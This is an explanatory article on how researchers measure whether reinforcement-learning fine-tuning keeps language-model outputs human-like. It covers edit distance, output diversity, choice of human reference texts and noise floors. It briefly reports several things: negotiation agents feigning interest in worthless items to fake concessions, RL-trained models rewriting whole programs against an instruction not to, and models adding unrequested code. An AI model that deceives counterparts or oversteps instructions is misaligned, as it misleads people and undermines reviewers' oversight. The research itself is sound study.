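# How to measure whether reinforcement learning fine-tuning keeps a language model's outputs human-like

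## What RL fine-tuning does to outputs, and what human-like means here

Reinforcement learning (RL) fine-tuning trains a language model further after it has learned to predict text. The model generates outputs, a reward function scores each one, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers use it to make models better at following instructions, solving mathematical problems and writing code. The outputs can also change in ways that the reward function does not score. A model may start to make larger edits to code, tell a narrower range of stories, or write in a style that few people use. Researchers look for such changes by counting edits, comparing the variety of outputs, estimating the distance between two bodies of text, and inspecting the probabilities that a model assigns to human writing.

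### From base model to assistant

A language model is first pretrained on a very large body of text, most of it written by people. It learns to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. Formally, pretraining minimises the average of −log p(u | c), where c is the context and u is the text that came next. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* that this amounts to minimising a KL divergence, a measure of the gap between two probability distributions, here those of the human text and the model. With representative data and enough training, the resulting base model would continue a text in each possible way about as often as people do. Real base models only approximate this and sometimes wander off the subject, but their training objective measures resemblance to human text.

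A base model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, uses the term for all training after the large-scale pretraining run. Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers pair prompts with good responses and train the model to reproduce the responses. The model still learns to predict the next token, but from a much smaller and more selective set of texts.

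RL fine-tuning changes the model's training objective. In RL from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of outputs, a separate reward model learns to predict their choices, and training makes outputs with a high predicted score more likely. A related method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the language model directly on these comparisons, without a reward model. In RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the output, for example by running unit tests on code or comparing a final answer with the known answer.

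Olmo 3, an openly documented model family from the Allen Institute for AI, illustrates how much data each training stage can use. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), pretraining the 7-billion-parameter base model used 6 trillion tokens. The reasoning version then went through SFT on about 2.3 million examples, DPO on about 200,000 pairs and RLVR on about 105,000 prompts. *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers' own report, gives the same order, and *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes it for the Tülu 3 models too. This order is conventional, but developers sometimes depart from it. According to *Represented but misread* (2026), Apertus 1.5 puts RL before DPO and adds a final alignment stage. The "RL-Zero" versions of Olmo 3 go straight from the base model to RL.

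To measure the effect of RL, one has to compare the model after RL with its starting model, the checkpoint from which the RL run began. Comparing the base model with the finished assistant mixes the effects of every training stage. For example, the SFT examples for Olmo 3's reasoning version came from two other language models, so its outputs may have moved away from human writing before RL began.

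### What the reward leaves unscored

Suppose a function should return the largest number in a list, but gives the wrong answer when every number is negative:

```python
def largest(numbers):
    best = 0
    for n in numbers:
        if n > best:
            best = n
    return best
```

One repair changes only the second line, to `best = numbers[0]`. Another replaces the whole body with `return sorted(numbers)[-1]`. Both return the right answer for any non-empty list of numbers, pass the tests, and earn a reward of 1.

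A common algorithm for RLVR, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several outputs for one prompt and subtracts the group's average reward from each output's reward. In its simplest form, it then raises or lowers the probability of each output in proportion to the difference. If a group contains the one-line repair, the rewrite and two failed attempts, the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the average is 0.5. The one-line repair and the rewrite therefore get the same adjustment, +0.5, and each failed attempt gets −0.5.

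RL fine-tuning can change the mix of small repairs and rewrites even when the reward contains no term for rewrites. As an invented example, suppose the model's small repairs pass 40% of the time and its rewrites pass 60% of the time. If a share *s* of its attempts are rewrites, the expected reward is 0.4(1 − *s*) + 0.6*s*, or 0.4 + 0.2*s*. This is highest when *s* = 1, so training pushes the model towards rewriting everything. If the two pass rates were equal, every value of *s* would earn the same reward, and the share could drift because of randomness in sampling. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) reports wholesale rewriting in an actual bug-fixing experiment, even though the prompt included an instruction not to start from scratch.

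To limit how far training moves the model, developers can add a penalty on the KL divergence between the model in training and a reference model, usually the starting model. The penalty applies to the model's probabilities in general, and it also has no term for the size of an edit. The RL stage of Olmo 3 does not use this penalty.

RLHF rewards measure more than a test suite does, because people's choices depend on style as well as correctness. But each output still receives only a single number. Training can spread a trait through all of the outputs if the trait raises that number slightly, while traits that don't affect the number are free to vary.

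### Language drift in early dialogue agents

Researchers saw this problem years before today's assistants, in small dialogue agents rewarded for completing a task. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) built agents that bargained in English over books, hats and balls. They trained a network to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people, then improved it with RL by having it negotiate with a copy of itself. When they updated both copies, the dialogue diverged from human language. So they froze one copy and trained the other, making one supervised update after every four RL updates.

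Some divergence remained. The perplexity of human messages, which is lower when a model gives those messages higher probability, rose from 5.47 to 5.86 on the test set. Lewis and colleagues cautioned that this might reflect a different bargaining strategy rather than worse English. Few of the people who negotiated with the agents seemed to realise they were dealing with machines.

Later work called the phenomenon language drift. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) measured it in a game where one model translated French image captions into English and a second translated that English into German. The first model was rewarded according to the probability that the second gave to the correct German sentence, with no reward for the quality of the English. The German's BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, rose from 16.30 to 24.51,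 while the English's fell from 27.18 to 12.38. One message about an old man looking at a table ended in "table table table", and one trained model used "punk" for "child" in 15 of 35 cases. The second model still often translated such messages into usable German.

Most of the German gain did not depend on damaging the English. When Lee and colleagues froze the first model and trained only the second, the German score still reached 22.37. Training the first model too added about 2 points to the German score and lowered the English score by nearly 15. When they added two terms to the reward, one for fluent English and one for agreement with the captioned picture, the German score rose to about 28 and the English score recovered to between 23.65 and 26.24, depending on the text used for the fluency term. The fluency term alone restored less of the English score, because a sentence can be fluent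 and still have the wrong meaning.

Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) explained in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* that agents rewarded only for the task have no incentive to preserve the language they started with. Their remedy was to train a copy of the agent briefly on the task, have the original imitate the copy's messages, and repeat. Later that year, in *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning*, they reported that this remedy made human text less probable under the model, and they combined it with continued supervised training.

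Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, found a kind of drift that is harder to spot than ungrammatical messages. In their game, a speaker describes one of two pictures and a listener must identify it. They restricted the speaker to captions that people had written for the target picture, so RL could not make the messages ungrammatical or literally wrong. When RL adjusted only the speaker's choice of caption, human listeners picked the correct picture 92% of the time, and the listener trained alongside the speaker did so 88% of the time. When RL also adjusted both agents' image-processing networks, the trained listener's accuracy rose to 96% and people's fell to 88%. In one round, the message was "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures. The human listener could only guess, but the trained listener chose correctly by using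 some convention that the two agents had developed.

### Three claims under one word

Although a person had written every message in that game, the trained speaker did not use the messages as a person would. Whether its language was human-like depends on which of at least three claims one means, and people often merge them.

*Plausibility* means that a person could have written a given output. *Distributional match* means that, in a set of outputs, each kind appears about as often as it does among people's responses to the same prompts. *Preference* means that people like an output better than some alternative.

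Plausibility is much the weaker of the two claims about resemblance. Kang and colleagues point out that a simulator of chat users can produce messages that look reasonable one at a time and still model the population poorly, because it keeps producing similar messages. The story-writing experiment of Damani and colleagues shows the same problem. After RL that rewarded success against human stories, as decided by a judge, more than half of the model's stories had an ominous tone, compared with about 10% of the human ones. It is strange for most stories in a collection to be ominous, even though a single ominous story is not strange.

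The same training raised the share of comparisons that the model's stories won, so preference and distributional match moved in opposite directions. The judge was itself a language model, so the result is less direct evidence of what people like. If a model's stories had exactly the human distribution, a judge comparing them with randomly drawn human stories for the same prompts would pick the model's story half of the time. A win rate of 80% would therefore be evidence that the model does not write as people do, and so would a win rate of 20%. Even a win rate of 50% would be weak evidence of a match, since a model that alternated between excellent and dreadful stories could reach it. Preference is worth measuring for its own sake, but it does not show how closely a model's outputs resemble human writing.

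The usual measures bear on different claims:

| Measure | What it captures | Claim it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Edit distance | How much of a given text or program the model changed | Plausibility of one edit; distributional match, if compared with the spread of human edit sizes |
| Win rate | How often a judge picks the model's output over a named opponent's | Preference |
| Output diversity | How much a model's outputs differ from one another | Distributional match, as regards variety only |
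| Total variation distance | The gap between model and human shares of chosen categories, such as tone | Distributional match, for those categories |
| Discriminator | How well a classifier separates human outputs from model outputs | Plausibility of one output; distributional match over many |
| KL divergence from the starting model | How far training moved the model's probabilities | None directly, since the starting model may not be human-like itself |
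| Likelihood of human responses | The probability that a model gives to what people actually wrote or chose | Distributional match |

### Why keep outputs human-like, and when not to

For code, the reason is mostly practical. Someone has to review each change before it goes into use. A reviewer can check a one-line repair against the familiar code around it, while a replacement program has to be read from scratch and may behave differently on inputs that no test covers. Damani and colleagues argue that a correct but unrecognisable rewrite may be of little value to a programmer, and they note that human patches tend to change as little as possible. Reviewers need small edits, and human fixes are a useful standard because they are usually small.

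In creative writing, the loss of variety is visible only across many stories. If a thousand people each ask for a story and all get an ominous one, no reader has a complaint about their own story, but the group has lost variety that none of them can detect from a single copy.

A model most needs to resemble people when it stands in for them. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026), whose title states its finding for post-training as a whole, lists uses such as simulated patients for training psychiatrists, simulated learners for designing curricula, and forecasts of how a population will respond to a policy. Developers also use simulated users to train and test dialogue systems. Kang and colleagues observe that real users are often ambiguous, resistant or off task. A system that has practised only on clear, cooperative simulated users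 is poorly prepared for them.

Other departures from human-like output are intended. People reason with shortcuts that lead to predictable errors. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models may pick up these habits from human text and that training for correct answers then overwrites them. This is an improvement in a model that checks invoices. Assistants also need a consistent voice across conversations, whereas voice varies from one human writer to another.

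Lewis and colleagues' negotiation agent was too willing to compromise when it only imitated people, so they used RL to make it bargain harder. They also found cases where goal-driven agents feigned interest in a worthless item and later gave it up as a "concession". Both departures from imitation served the reward, but a developer might want the harder bargaining without the feigned interest.

How human-like a model should be depends on its role, sometimes even within a single product. In tutoring software, a simulated pupil should make the subtraction errors that real pupils make, about as often as they do, while the tutor that corrects those errors should make none.

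## Choosing the human text, the comparison models and the samples

Measuring whether RL keeps a model's outputs human-like requires deciding which property to preserve, which human texts to compare with, which checkpoints to measure and how to sample from them. These choices can determine the result. For example, the same training can appear to move a model's style away from human writing or towards it, depending on who wrote the human texts.

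### Name the property

Measuring whether outputs are "human-like" requires features that a program can compute in the same way on human and model texts, such as the number of changed lines in a bug fix or the share of stories with an ominous tone. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) gives a general method, in which a program lists the frequencies of chosen linguistic features in each text and a distance function compares the human lists with the model's. It compares texts within one register at a time, where a register is the variety of language used in a particular situation, such as news or conversation.

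It is best to specify the property to test before looking at the outputs, because testing enough features will almost always turn up some change to report. Someone who tests 24 features at the usual 5% significance level should expect about one false alarm (24 × 0.05 = 1.2) even if the model matches people perfectly.

### Whose writing, for what task, from what date

The human texts should answer the same request as the model's outputs. For example, testing whether a model's bug fixes are larger than people's requires people's fixes for the same bugs. Code changes in general also include new features and reformatted files, so the fixes of a model that rewrote everything might seem small by comparison.

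Some studies match the human and model texts less closely. *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026) compares 1,000 outputs per model on varied topics with a human baseline of 100,000 documents, about 30 million tokens, chosen to resemble the models' training data. A baseline this large gives precise frequencies even for rare features. Because it resembles the training data, it suits tests of whether a model has departed from the text it learned from. But writing a document and replying to a prompt are different tasks, so part of any gap between the human and model texts may come from the task rather than the author.

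A more controlled design gives the model the opening of a human-written text and uses the rest of that text as the reference. Anand, Singh and colleagues did this in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) with scientific abstracts, fiction, opinion pieces, college essays and news. For each word in a continuation, they found the longest run of words starting there that also appears in a large corpus of text from before 2023, then averaged the lengths of these runs. In every domain, the average was highest for human continuations, lower for base models and lowest for post-trained models. The corpus overlaps with the sources of some of the human texts, which gives them an advantage, so the gap between base and post-trained models is more informative.

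The 2023 cut-off is meant to exclude texts that people may have written partly with ChatGPT or its successors, which have been available since late 2022. Including such texts would make the human reference more like the models' output and shrink the measured gap. Older texts avoid this problem, but subjects and style change over the decades for reasons unrelated to RL. Commissioning new writing under supervision solves both problems but costs more.

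The human text should come from the kind of people the model is meant to resemble, so a simulated patient should be compared with patients. For a story-writing assistant, no group of writers is obviously the right one, so it is sensible to try more than one reference. *LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity* (2025) includes a small test of this kind, using a question set with several approved answers per question. Replacing each original human answer with the longest unused alternative changed the scale of the scores. Instruction-tuned models still scored as more novel than their base versions, but two instruction-tuned models of different sizes swapped ranks.

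### One model against three groups of writers

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) designed the study in *Narrative Flattening* around the choice of human reference. They used 3,023 stories that *The New Yorker* published between 1945 and 2019; 230 stories from Tell Me a Story, a corpus that 28 recruited writers produced in guided workshops; and 100 stories from StoryStar, a website where anyone can publish without review. They cut each story after 40%, 60%, 80% and 90% of its sentences. Four checkpoints of OLMo 32B (Base, SFT, DPO and RLVR) each wrote five continuations from every cut, and the story's original ending served as the human reference.

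One of their measures captures how unevenly a story moves between topics. An embedding model turns each sentence into a list of 3,072 numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings are close together. The distance between one sentence and the next is a topic jump. The score is the standard deviation of a continuation's jumps divided by their mean. For example, if five sentences produce jumps of 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.4, the mean is 1.1 and the standard deviation is 0.2, so the score is about 0.18. If all four jumps were 1.1, the mean would be the same but the score would be 0.

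For *New Yorker* stories, the human endings scored about 0.105 on average. The Base model's score was 8.0% lower, SFT's was 15.1% lower, and DPO's and RLVR's were both 22.2% lower, at 0.081. The RLVR model's average jump was slightly longer than the human one (1.167 against 1.133), so its lower score came from jumps that were more alike, not from shorter jumps. Li and colleagues also recalculated the scores after shuffling the sentences within each continuation 200 times. Human endings scored 0.023 higher in their real order than when shuffled, but the RLVR model's continuations scored only 0.005 higher, so the model had lost most of the unevenness that comes from how a writer arranges sentences.

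The study also measured emotion and style. A classifier labelled the main emotion in each sentence, and the study added up the shares of sentences labelled as conflict or as surprise and curiosity. For style, it used a second embedding model, designed to ignore content, and calculated the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which is larger when two sets of embeddings lie further apart.

| Human reference | Topic unevenness, people → RLVR | Emotionally charged sentences, people → RLVR | Style distance from people, SFT → RLVR |
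|---|---|---|---|
| *The New Yorker* | 0.105 → 0.081 | 41.0% → 20.7% | 0.406 → 0.516 |
| Tell Me a Story | 0.098 → 0.081 | 26.5% → 19.5% | 0.054 → 0.018 |
| StoryStar | 0.110 → 0.085 | 23.2% → 17.3% | 0.021 → 0.018 |

The RLVR model writes much the same way whichever collection it is continuing, but the human writing differs between collections, so the gap between the two depends heavily on which collection is used. The gap on emotion is 20 percentage points for *The New Yorker* and 6 or 7 for the other collections. Between SFT and RLVR, the model's style moved away from *The New Yorker* and towards the workshop stories, so a researcher who had only the workshop stories would have reported that the later training made the model's style more human.

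Li and colleagues conclude that post-training compresses professional fiction most. Their figures support this for emotion and style but not for topic movement, which drops at least as much for StoryStar as for *The New Yorker*. In style, *New Yorker* stories are up to 0.61 away from the other human collections, which is further than they are from the RLVR model. Li and colleagues rescaled the measure for each comparison, so these distances are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that a model can be far from one group of writers and still be within the range of human style.

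The three collections differ in age as well as in the standing of their writers. Many of the *New Yorker* stories are decades older than the rest, which may explain some of their distance in style. Li and colleagues collected the StoryStar stories in February 2026, and people can post stories on such a site that a chatbot helped to write. If some did, the small gaps measured for StoryStar underestimate the true gaps. The emotion classifier labelled only 66% of test sentences correctly, although the researchers' simulations indicate that its errors make the gaps look smaller than they are. The researchers did not ask readers whether the continuations felt flat.

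### Measure the checkpoint just before RL

By the end of post-training, topic unevenness on *The New Yorker* was 22% below the human level, but RL contributed none of that gap. DPO had already lowered the score to 0.081. The share of emotionally charged sentences fell from 36.6% to 22.0% during DPO and only from 22.0% to 20.7% during RL. If Li and colleagues had measured only the Base and final models, readers could easily have blamed RL for changes that SFT and DPO had made.

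The comparison therefore has to begin with the model that RL started from, which can take some reading to identify. In the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 family, the RL run of the Instruct version starts from a DPO checkpoint. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, the Instruct version's SFT stage started from the SFT checkpoint of the reasoning version rather than from Base, so a comparison of Base with Instruct-SFT covers two rounds of SFT.

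A correct before-and-after pair shows that the outputs changed during the RL run, but not whether another kind of training on the same problems would have changed them too. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) trained copies of the same base models on the same mathematics problems, some with RLVR and some with SFT. The copies reached different accuracies, which might have affected their writing, so Sullivan and Koller also compared checkpoints at which the two methods were about equally accurate. They repeated every run with five random seeds. Most studies of published models have only one run of each training stage, so they can't measure how much of a difference is due to chance.

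Sampling from several checkpoints saved during the run adds evidence, because a steady change is harder to attribute to one odd checkpoint. *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) sampled 32 outputs for each of 300 prompts at several points in an RLVR run and found that three measures of diversity fell steadily. Those prompts came from the training set, and the paper explores whether this loss of variety can reveal which prompts a model trained on. The fall may be smaller on new prompts, so anyone interested in a model's general behaviour should measure it on prompts that the RL run did not use.

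### Keep prompts, sampling and length equal

A base model and an assistant usually receive different prompts. In the story study, the Base model received only the opening of the story. The later checkpoints received it in a chat message with an instruction to continue it in the same style for about a given number of words. The step from Base to SFT therefore changed both the model and the prompt.

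Li and colleagues checked how much this mattered by giving the Base model a similar instruction as plain text. On *The New Yorker*, the instruction reduced the model's variation in style from story to story from 3.02 times the human level to 0.70 times. The SFT model's variation was 0.52 times the human level, so the instruction alone could account for 2.32 of the apparent loss of 2.50 between Base and SFT, or 93%. The instruction made little difference to style in the other two collections.

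The instruction had the opposite effect on topic unevenness, raising the Base model's score from 0.093 to 0.100 on the matched stories used for this check, close to the human score of 0.101. The 8% shortfall at Base may therefore be due more to the prompt than to pretraining, in which case SFT and DPO caused nearly all of the decline on *The New Yorker*. This problem doesn't affect comparisons among SFT, DPO and RLVR, because those checkpoints shared a prompt format. When an RL run starts directly from a base model, it is worth measuring both checkpoints in both formats.

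Temperature is a setting that controls how strongly sampling favours likely words. If a model gives two possible next words probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 at temperature 1, it gives them about 0.91 and 0.09 at temperature 0.6, and 0.76 and 0.24 at temperature 1.2. Li and colleagues sampled at 1.2, *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* reports outputs at 0.7, and the Olmo 3 diversity study used 0.6 throughout, even though the recommended setting for the Base model is 1.0. Because these temperatures differ, the levels of variety in these studies are not comparable. Within a study, sampling every model at the same temperature isolates the effect of training, while sampling each model at its recommended temperature gives outputs closer to what users see. The two methods can give different answers, so a thorough study reports both.

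The number of outputs to sample per prompt depends on the property being measured. Measuring how much a model varies on one prompt takes at least two outputs, and the Olmo 3 study drew 16. Human text often has only one response per prompt. Each *New Yorker* story, for example, has one real ending, so Li and colleagues could compare the variety of model and human endings across stories but not for a single story. For single stories, they could compare the model only with its earlier checkpoints. The variation among its five continuations fell to 0.37 times the Base level after DPO and was 0.43 times that level after RLVR. Measuring how much people vary on one prompt requires responses from several people.

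Length distorts many measures. The Base model's *New Yorker* continuations averaged 12 sentences, while the human endings averaged 56. An average over a few sentences is noisy, and this noise can be mistaken for variety between stories. When Li and colleagues standardized every continuation to eight sentences, the Base model's style variation fell from 6.0 to 2.5 times the human level. The RLVR model's style variation remained far below the human level, at 0.29 times.

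Anand and colleagues controlled length more strictly, keeping a model's continuation only if its character count was within 20% of the human continuation's. This makes the remaining texts comparable, but if RL has taught a model to write longer texts, the filter removes the evidence. A study that uses such a filter should also report the lengths before filtering and how many outputs it removed.

### The noise floor

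Two samples of human text differ from each other. The value a measure takes when comparing them is its noise floor, and a measured distance between model and human text means little without knowing that value.

Imagine a population of human stories with five equally common tones. Two researchers each draw 200 stories and work out the share with each tone. The true distance between their sources is 0, since they draw from the same population, but their shares won't agree exactly. For any one tone:

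- The variance of the difference between the two shares is 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 / 200 = 0.0016, so its standard deviation is 0.04.
- Differences of this kind follow a roughly normal distribution, whose average absolute size is about 0.8 times the standard deviation, here 0.032.

Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences over all the categories, so its expected value is ½ × 5 × 0.032, or about 0.08. In samples of this size, a distance of 0.09 between a model's stories and the human ones would be almost no evidence of a change.

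For *k* equally likely categories and *n* texts in each sample, the same steps give a floor of about √((*k* − 1) / (π*n*)). Using four times as many texts halves this floor, to 0.04 in this example. Sorting the original 200 texts into 20 tones instead of five raises it to 0.17. *Minimax Estimation of the L1 Distance* (2017) proves a similar relation for estimates of the L1 distance, which is twice the total variation distance. When the two distributions are uniform and identical, the bias is at least of the order of √(*k*/*n*). Finer categories describe texts in more detail but need much larger samples to keep the floor low.

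Subtracting the floor from the measured distance is wrong because chance inflates the distance most when the two distributions are nearly the same. When one share is truly much larger than the other, random error is about as likely to shrink the difference as to enlarge it.

In practice, tones are not equally common, and many measures have no simple formula. Researchers can instead split the human texts at random into two groups, calculate the measure between them, and repeat this about a thousand times. A model's distance from the human texts is convincing evidence of a difference if it exceeds nearly all of these human-to-human values. The groups must be as large as the samples in the real comparison. With 400 human texts, for example, researchers can form groups of 200 and compare 200 model texts with 200 human ones. Texts that share a source should stay in the same group, because five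 continuations of one story carry less information than one continuation of each of five stories. For this reason, Li and colleagues resampled whole stories for most of their error estimates.

Some studies use the variation among human texts to judge how far a model's output is from human writing. *Kathleen Writes* (2026) uses 400 human passages to define a distance scale on which other human text scores 1.0. Two small models with cautious sampling settings scored about 3.3. *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* counts a feature as divergent only when its frequency differs from the human baseline by at least 10%, a threshold based on how much human texts vary.

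### Reasoning text needs its own measurement

Many models trained with RLVR write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning is often much longer than the answer. The Olmo 3 diversity study removed the reasoning before calculating any scores, so its results describe only final answers. Li and colleagues used the Instruct line of OLMo, which answers directly, so their results also describe only final answers. Outsiders may be unable to score the full reasoning of proprietary models. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, left out GPT-5, Claude and Gemini models because their developers supply only summaries of the reasoning.

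Testing whether final answers are human-like doesn't show whether the reasoning is, because the reward in RLVR usually depends only on the answer. Human reasoning to compare against is scarce, since people seldom write down thousands of words of deliberation. Researchers have tended to study whether a reader can follow a model's reasoning rather than whether a person might have written it.

Sullivan and Koller measured how legible a model's reasoning is by how early other models could predict its answer, with earlier prediction meaning more legible reasoning. They trained three base models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters (Llama, Gemma and Qwen) on GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems, and cut off each piece of reasoning at ten points, from 0% to 90% of its length. Three small instruction-tuned models then predicted the answer from each fragment, without seeing the problem. A prediction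 counted if it matched the trained model's answer, even if that answer was wrong.

For Llama and Gemma, reasoning was less legible after RLVR than after SFT, even between checkpoints of similar accuracy. For Qwen, there was almost no difference. Sullivan and Koller suggest that Qwen could already solve most of the problems and mainly had to learn to stop after answering, while Llama and Gemma had to develop new behaviour, including new ways of writing. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but the evidence for it is limited to three models and one exception.

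The readers in this test were language models, so it is not direct evidence about people. It also compares RLVR with SFT rather than with the base model. SFT trained models to imitate worked solutions, which may have made their reasoning unusually easy to follow, so some of the gap could come from an improvement under SFT rather than a decline under RL. Measuring the base models in the same way would help separate the two effects.

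Roytburg and colleagues gave weaker models increasingly long portions of reasoning written by 12 open models and recorded whether the weaker models reached the correct answer. More accurate models tended to write less helpful reasoning (a correlation of −0.39). GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12, but its reasoning was the second least helpful. However, Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked third in accuracy and wrote the most helpful reasoning. The study includes no checkpoints from before RL, so it can't show how RL changed these models. It also covers only problems that all the large models answered correctly, whereas Sullivan and Koller's test included reasoning that led to wrong answers.

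## Measuring the size of changes with edit distance

When a model repairs a program or revises a paragraph, it starts from an existing text, so researchers can measure how much it changed that text, usually with edit distance. Edit distance requires no judge or trained classifier, but the result depends on the units counted and on which two texts are compared.

### Counting the changes

The Levenshtein distance between two sequences is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. A simpler version allows only insertions and deletions. For sequences *a* and *b*, it is:

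d(*a*, *b*) = |*a*| + |*b*| − 2 × LCS(*a*, *b*)

Here |*a*| is the number of items in *a*, and LCS is the length of the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of items that appears in both sequences in the same order, though not necessarily side by side. Turning *a* into *b* requires deleting the items in *a* that are outside this series and adding the items in *b* that are outside it.

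Suppose a programmer mistakenly writes `(-1)^i` in Python for −1 to the power *i*, which should be `(-1)**i`. Each expression has six tokens, and they share five: `(`, `-`, `1`, `)` and `i`. Without substitutions, the edit distance is 6 + 6 − 2 × 5 = 2, because the correction takes one deletion and one insertion. With substitutions, it is 1. An edit that only inserts tokens has the same distance in both versions, so no fixed ratio converts one into the other.

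Edit distance also depends on the unit counted. In characters, the same correction has a distance of 2 with substitutions and 3 without, because `**` is two characters long. In lines, it counts as one substitution, as would rewriting the whole line. A language model's own tokeniser may divide code differently from Python's, so a study should use one tokeniser for every program it compares. *When Models Edit Too Much* (Zhu, Lim and Kan, 2026) uses Python's tokens and removes comments and formatting before counting.

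Many studies divide edit distance by length, because changing ten tokens alters a much larger share of a 20-token function than of a 300-token one. Zhu, Lim and Kan divide by the token count of the longer program, which keeps the result between 0 and 1. In *QiMeng-PRepair*, Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divide the number of changed lines by the number of lines in the buggy program, so their result can exceed 1 if a model replaces a short program with a long one. They acknowledge that dividing by length gives changing 1 line out of 3 the same score as changing 10 out of 30, although the larger change probably takes longer to review. Reporting the raw count alongside the normalised one shows this difference.

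### Distance from the bug and distance from the human fix

The edit distance from a buggy program to a model's fix measures how much the model changed. This is easy to confuse with the distance from the model's fix to a human fix of the same program, which measures how close the model came to one particular answer.

The `largest` function from earlier, with its faulty line `best = 0`, shows the difference. Suppose the human fix changes that line to `best = numbers[0]`. The table shows the number of token insertions and deletions in the body of the function, ignoring line breaks and indentation.

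| Model's output | Distance from the buggy program | Distance from the human fix |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0 | 3 |
| `best = numbers[0]` | 3 | 0 |
| `best = float('-inf')` | 5 | 8 |
| `return sorted(numbers)[-1]` as the whole body | 25 | 24 |

The repair in the third row, which starts from negative infinity, is correct and small, but it is further from the human fix than the buggy program is. Someone who measured only closeness to the human fix would therefore rank the buggy program above a working repair.

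In their bug-fixing experiment, Damani and colleagues measured edit distance from the buggy program. Their abstract on the ICML conference's website instead gives the measure as edit distance "to human fixes". Anyone comparing new results with theirs should use the full paper's version.

When a bug has many possible fixes, a patch's closeness to a single human fix is a poor test of whether it is human-like. *AgenticRepair* (2026) describes a system that submitted 298 patches for 300 security vulnerabilities, none of them identical to the reference patch. On average, the lines changed by both patches made up about 12% of the lines changed by either, while the overlap in changed files was 58%, so the system often edited the same files as the reference patch but wrote different code. These figures cover every submitted patch, so some of the difference may come from patches that didn't work.

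Very close agreement can also be suspicious. *PatchBench* (2026) scores how similar a patch is to the developer's own and treats any score above 0.75 as a sign of memorisation. It also cautions that a high score does not guarantee a correct patch.

### What RL does to the size of bug fixes

Damani and colleagues took their data from RunBugRun, a collection of submissions to programming competitions. Each example has a problem statement, a buggy program, unit tests and a human-written fix. They used 22,000 examples for training and 500 for testing, with no problem appearing in both sets.

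They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in four ways:

- SFT on the human fixes.
- RLVR, with a reward of 1 for passing every test.
- VARL, their own method, which multiplies that reward by a discriminator's estimate of the probability that a person wrote the fix.
- RL with the discriminator's estimate as the only reward.

All the RL runs started from the instruction-tuned model rather than the SFT checkpoint, because the human fixes included no reasoning for a model to imitate. Every prompt included an instruction not to rewrite the whole program.

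VARL raised accuracy from 50% to 65%, and the distribution of its edit sizes closely matched the human one. RLVR reached about the same accuracy with far larger edits, because of the wholesale rewriting described earlier. SFT and the discriminator-only run produced small edits but little improvement in accuracy. Damani and colleagues suggest that models can learn edit size from examples more easily than correctness, because the size of a human fix is visible in each example, while the reason it works has to be inferred. They present the edit distances in charts, without exact values, so the results are more useful for comparing their four methods with each other than with those in other studies.

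Ke and colleagues found the same effect and give figures for it. They trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder with GRPO to repair code in Python and in Verilog, a language for designing hardware. One version of the reward depended only on correctness. They report the share of all outputs that both pass the tests and make an edit no larger than the reference fix. Dividing this by the pass rate gives the share of working repairs that are at least as small as the reference:

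| Model and language | Before RL | Correctness reward | Reward with edit penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, Python | 63% | 43% | 86% |
| 7B, Python | 70% | 53% | 90% |
| 3B, Verilog | 74% | 39% | 71% |
| 7B, Verilog | 64% | 12% | 99% |

The correctness reward increased the pass rate in all four cases, but it also made working repairs larger. The combined score can rise even when edits get larger. For the 3B model on Python, it rose from 33.7% to 34.3% because the pass rate increased from 54% to 81%, which outweighed the larger edits. It is therefore better to report accuracy and edit size separately as well.

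The last column shows that RL does not have to enlarge edits. In this version, Ke and colleagues subtracted a penalty from each correct repair's reward that grew with the size of its edit relative to the other correct repairs in the same group. They applied the penalty only when most of the model's attempts at the problem were correct. The penalty was at most 0.05 in their main Python setting, but it had a large effect. When every repair in a group passes, GRPO has no other difference in reward to act on, so even a small penalty determines which repairs become more likely. With the penalty, the 7B model's pass rates were slightly higher, while the 3B model's pass rate was higher on Verilog and 1.5 points lower on Python.

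Large edits are also common in commercial models. Zhu and colleagues inserted one or two small bugs into each of 400 working Python functions, so they knew a minimal fix for every one. Half of these fixes changed a single token. They measured excess distance, the normalised size of the model's edit minus that of the known fix. If a one-token change would fix a 100-token function and a model substitutes 20 tokens, the excess is 0.20 − 0.01 = 0.19. Excess distance averaged 0.195 across 50 model configurations. In one case where a one-line change was enough, GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, adding input checks and other features that none of the tests required.

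Some accurate models made small edits. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 92% of the tasks with an excess of 0.07, while GPT-5.5 passed 81% with an excess of 0.30. Outsiders can't test the checkpoints from before RL, so these figures don't show how much of the difference RL caused.

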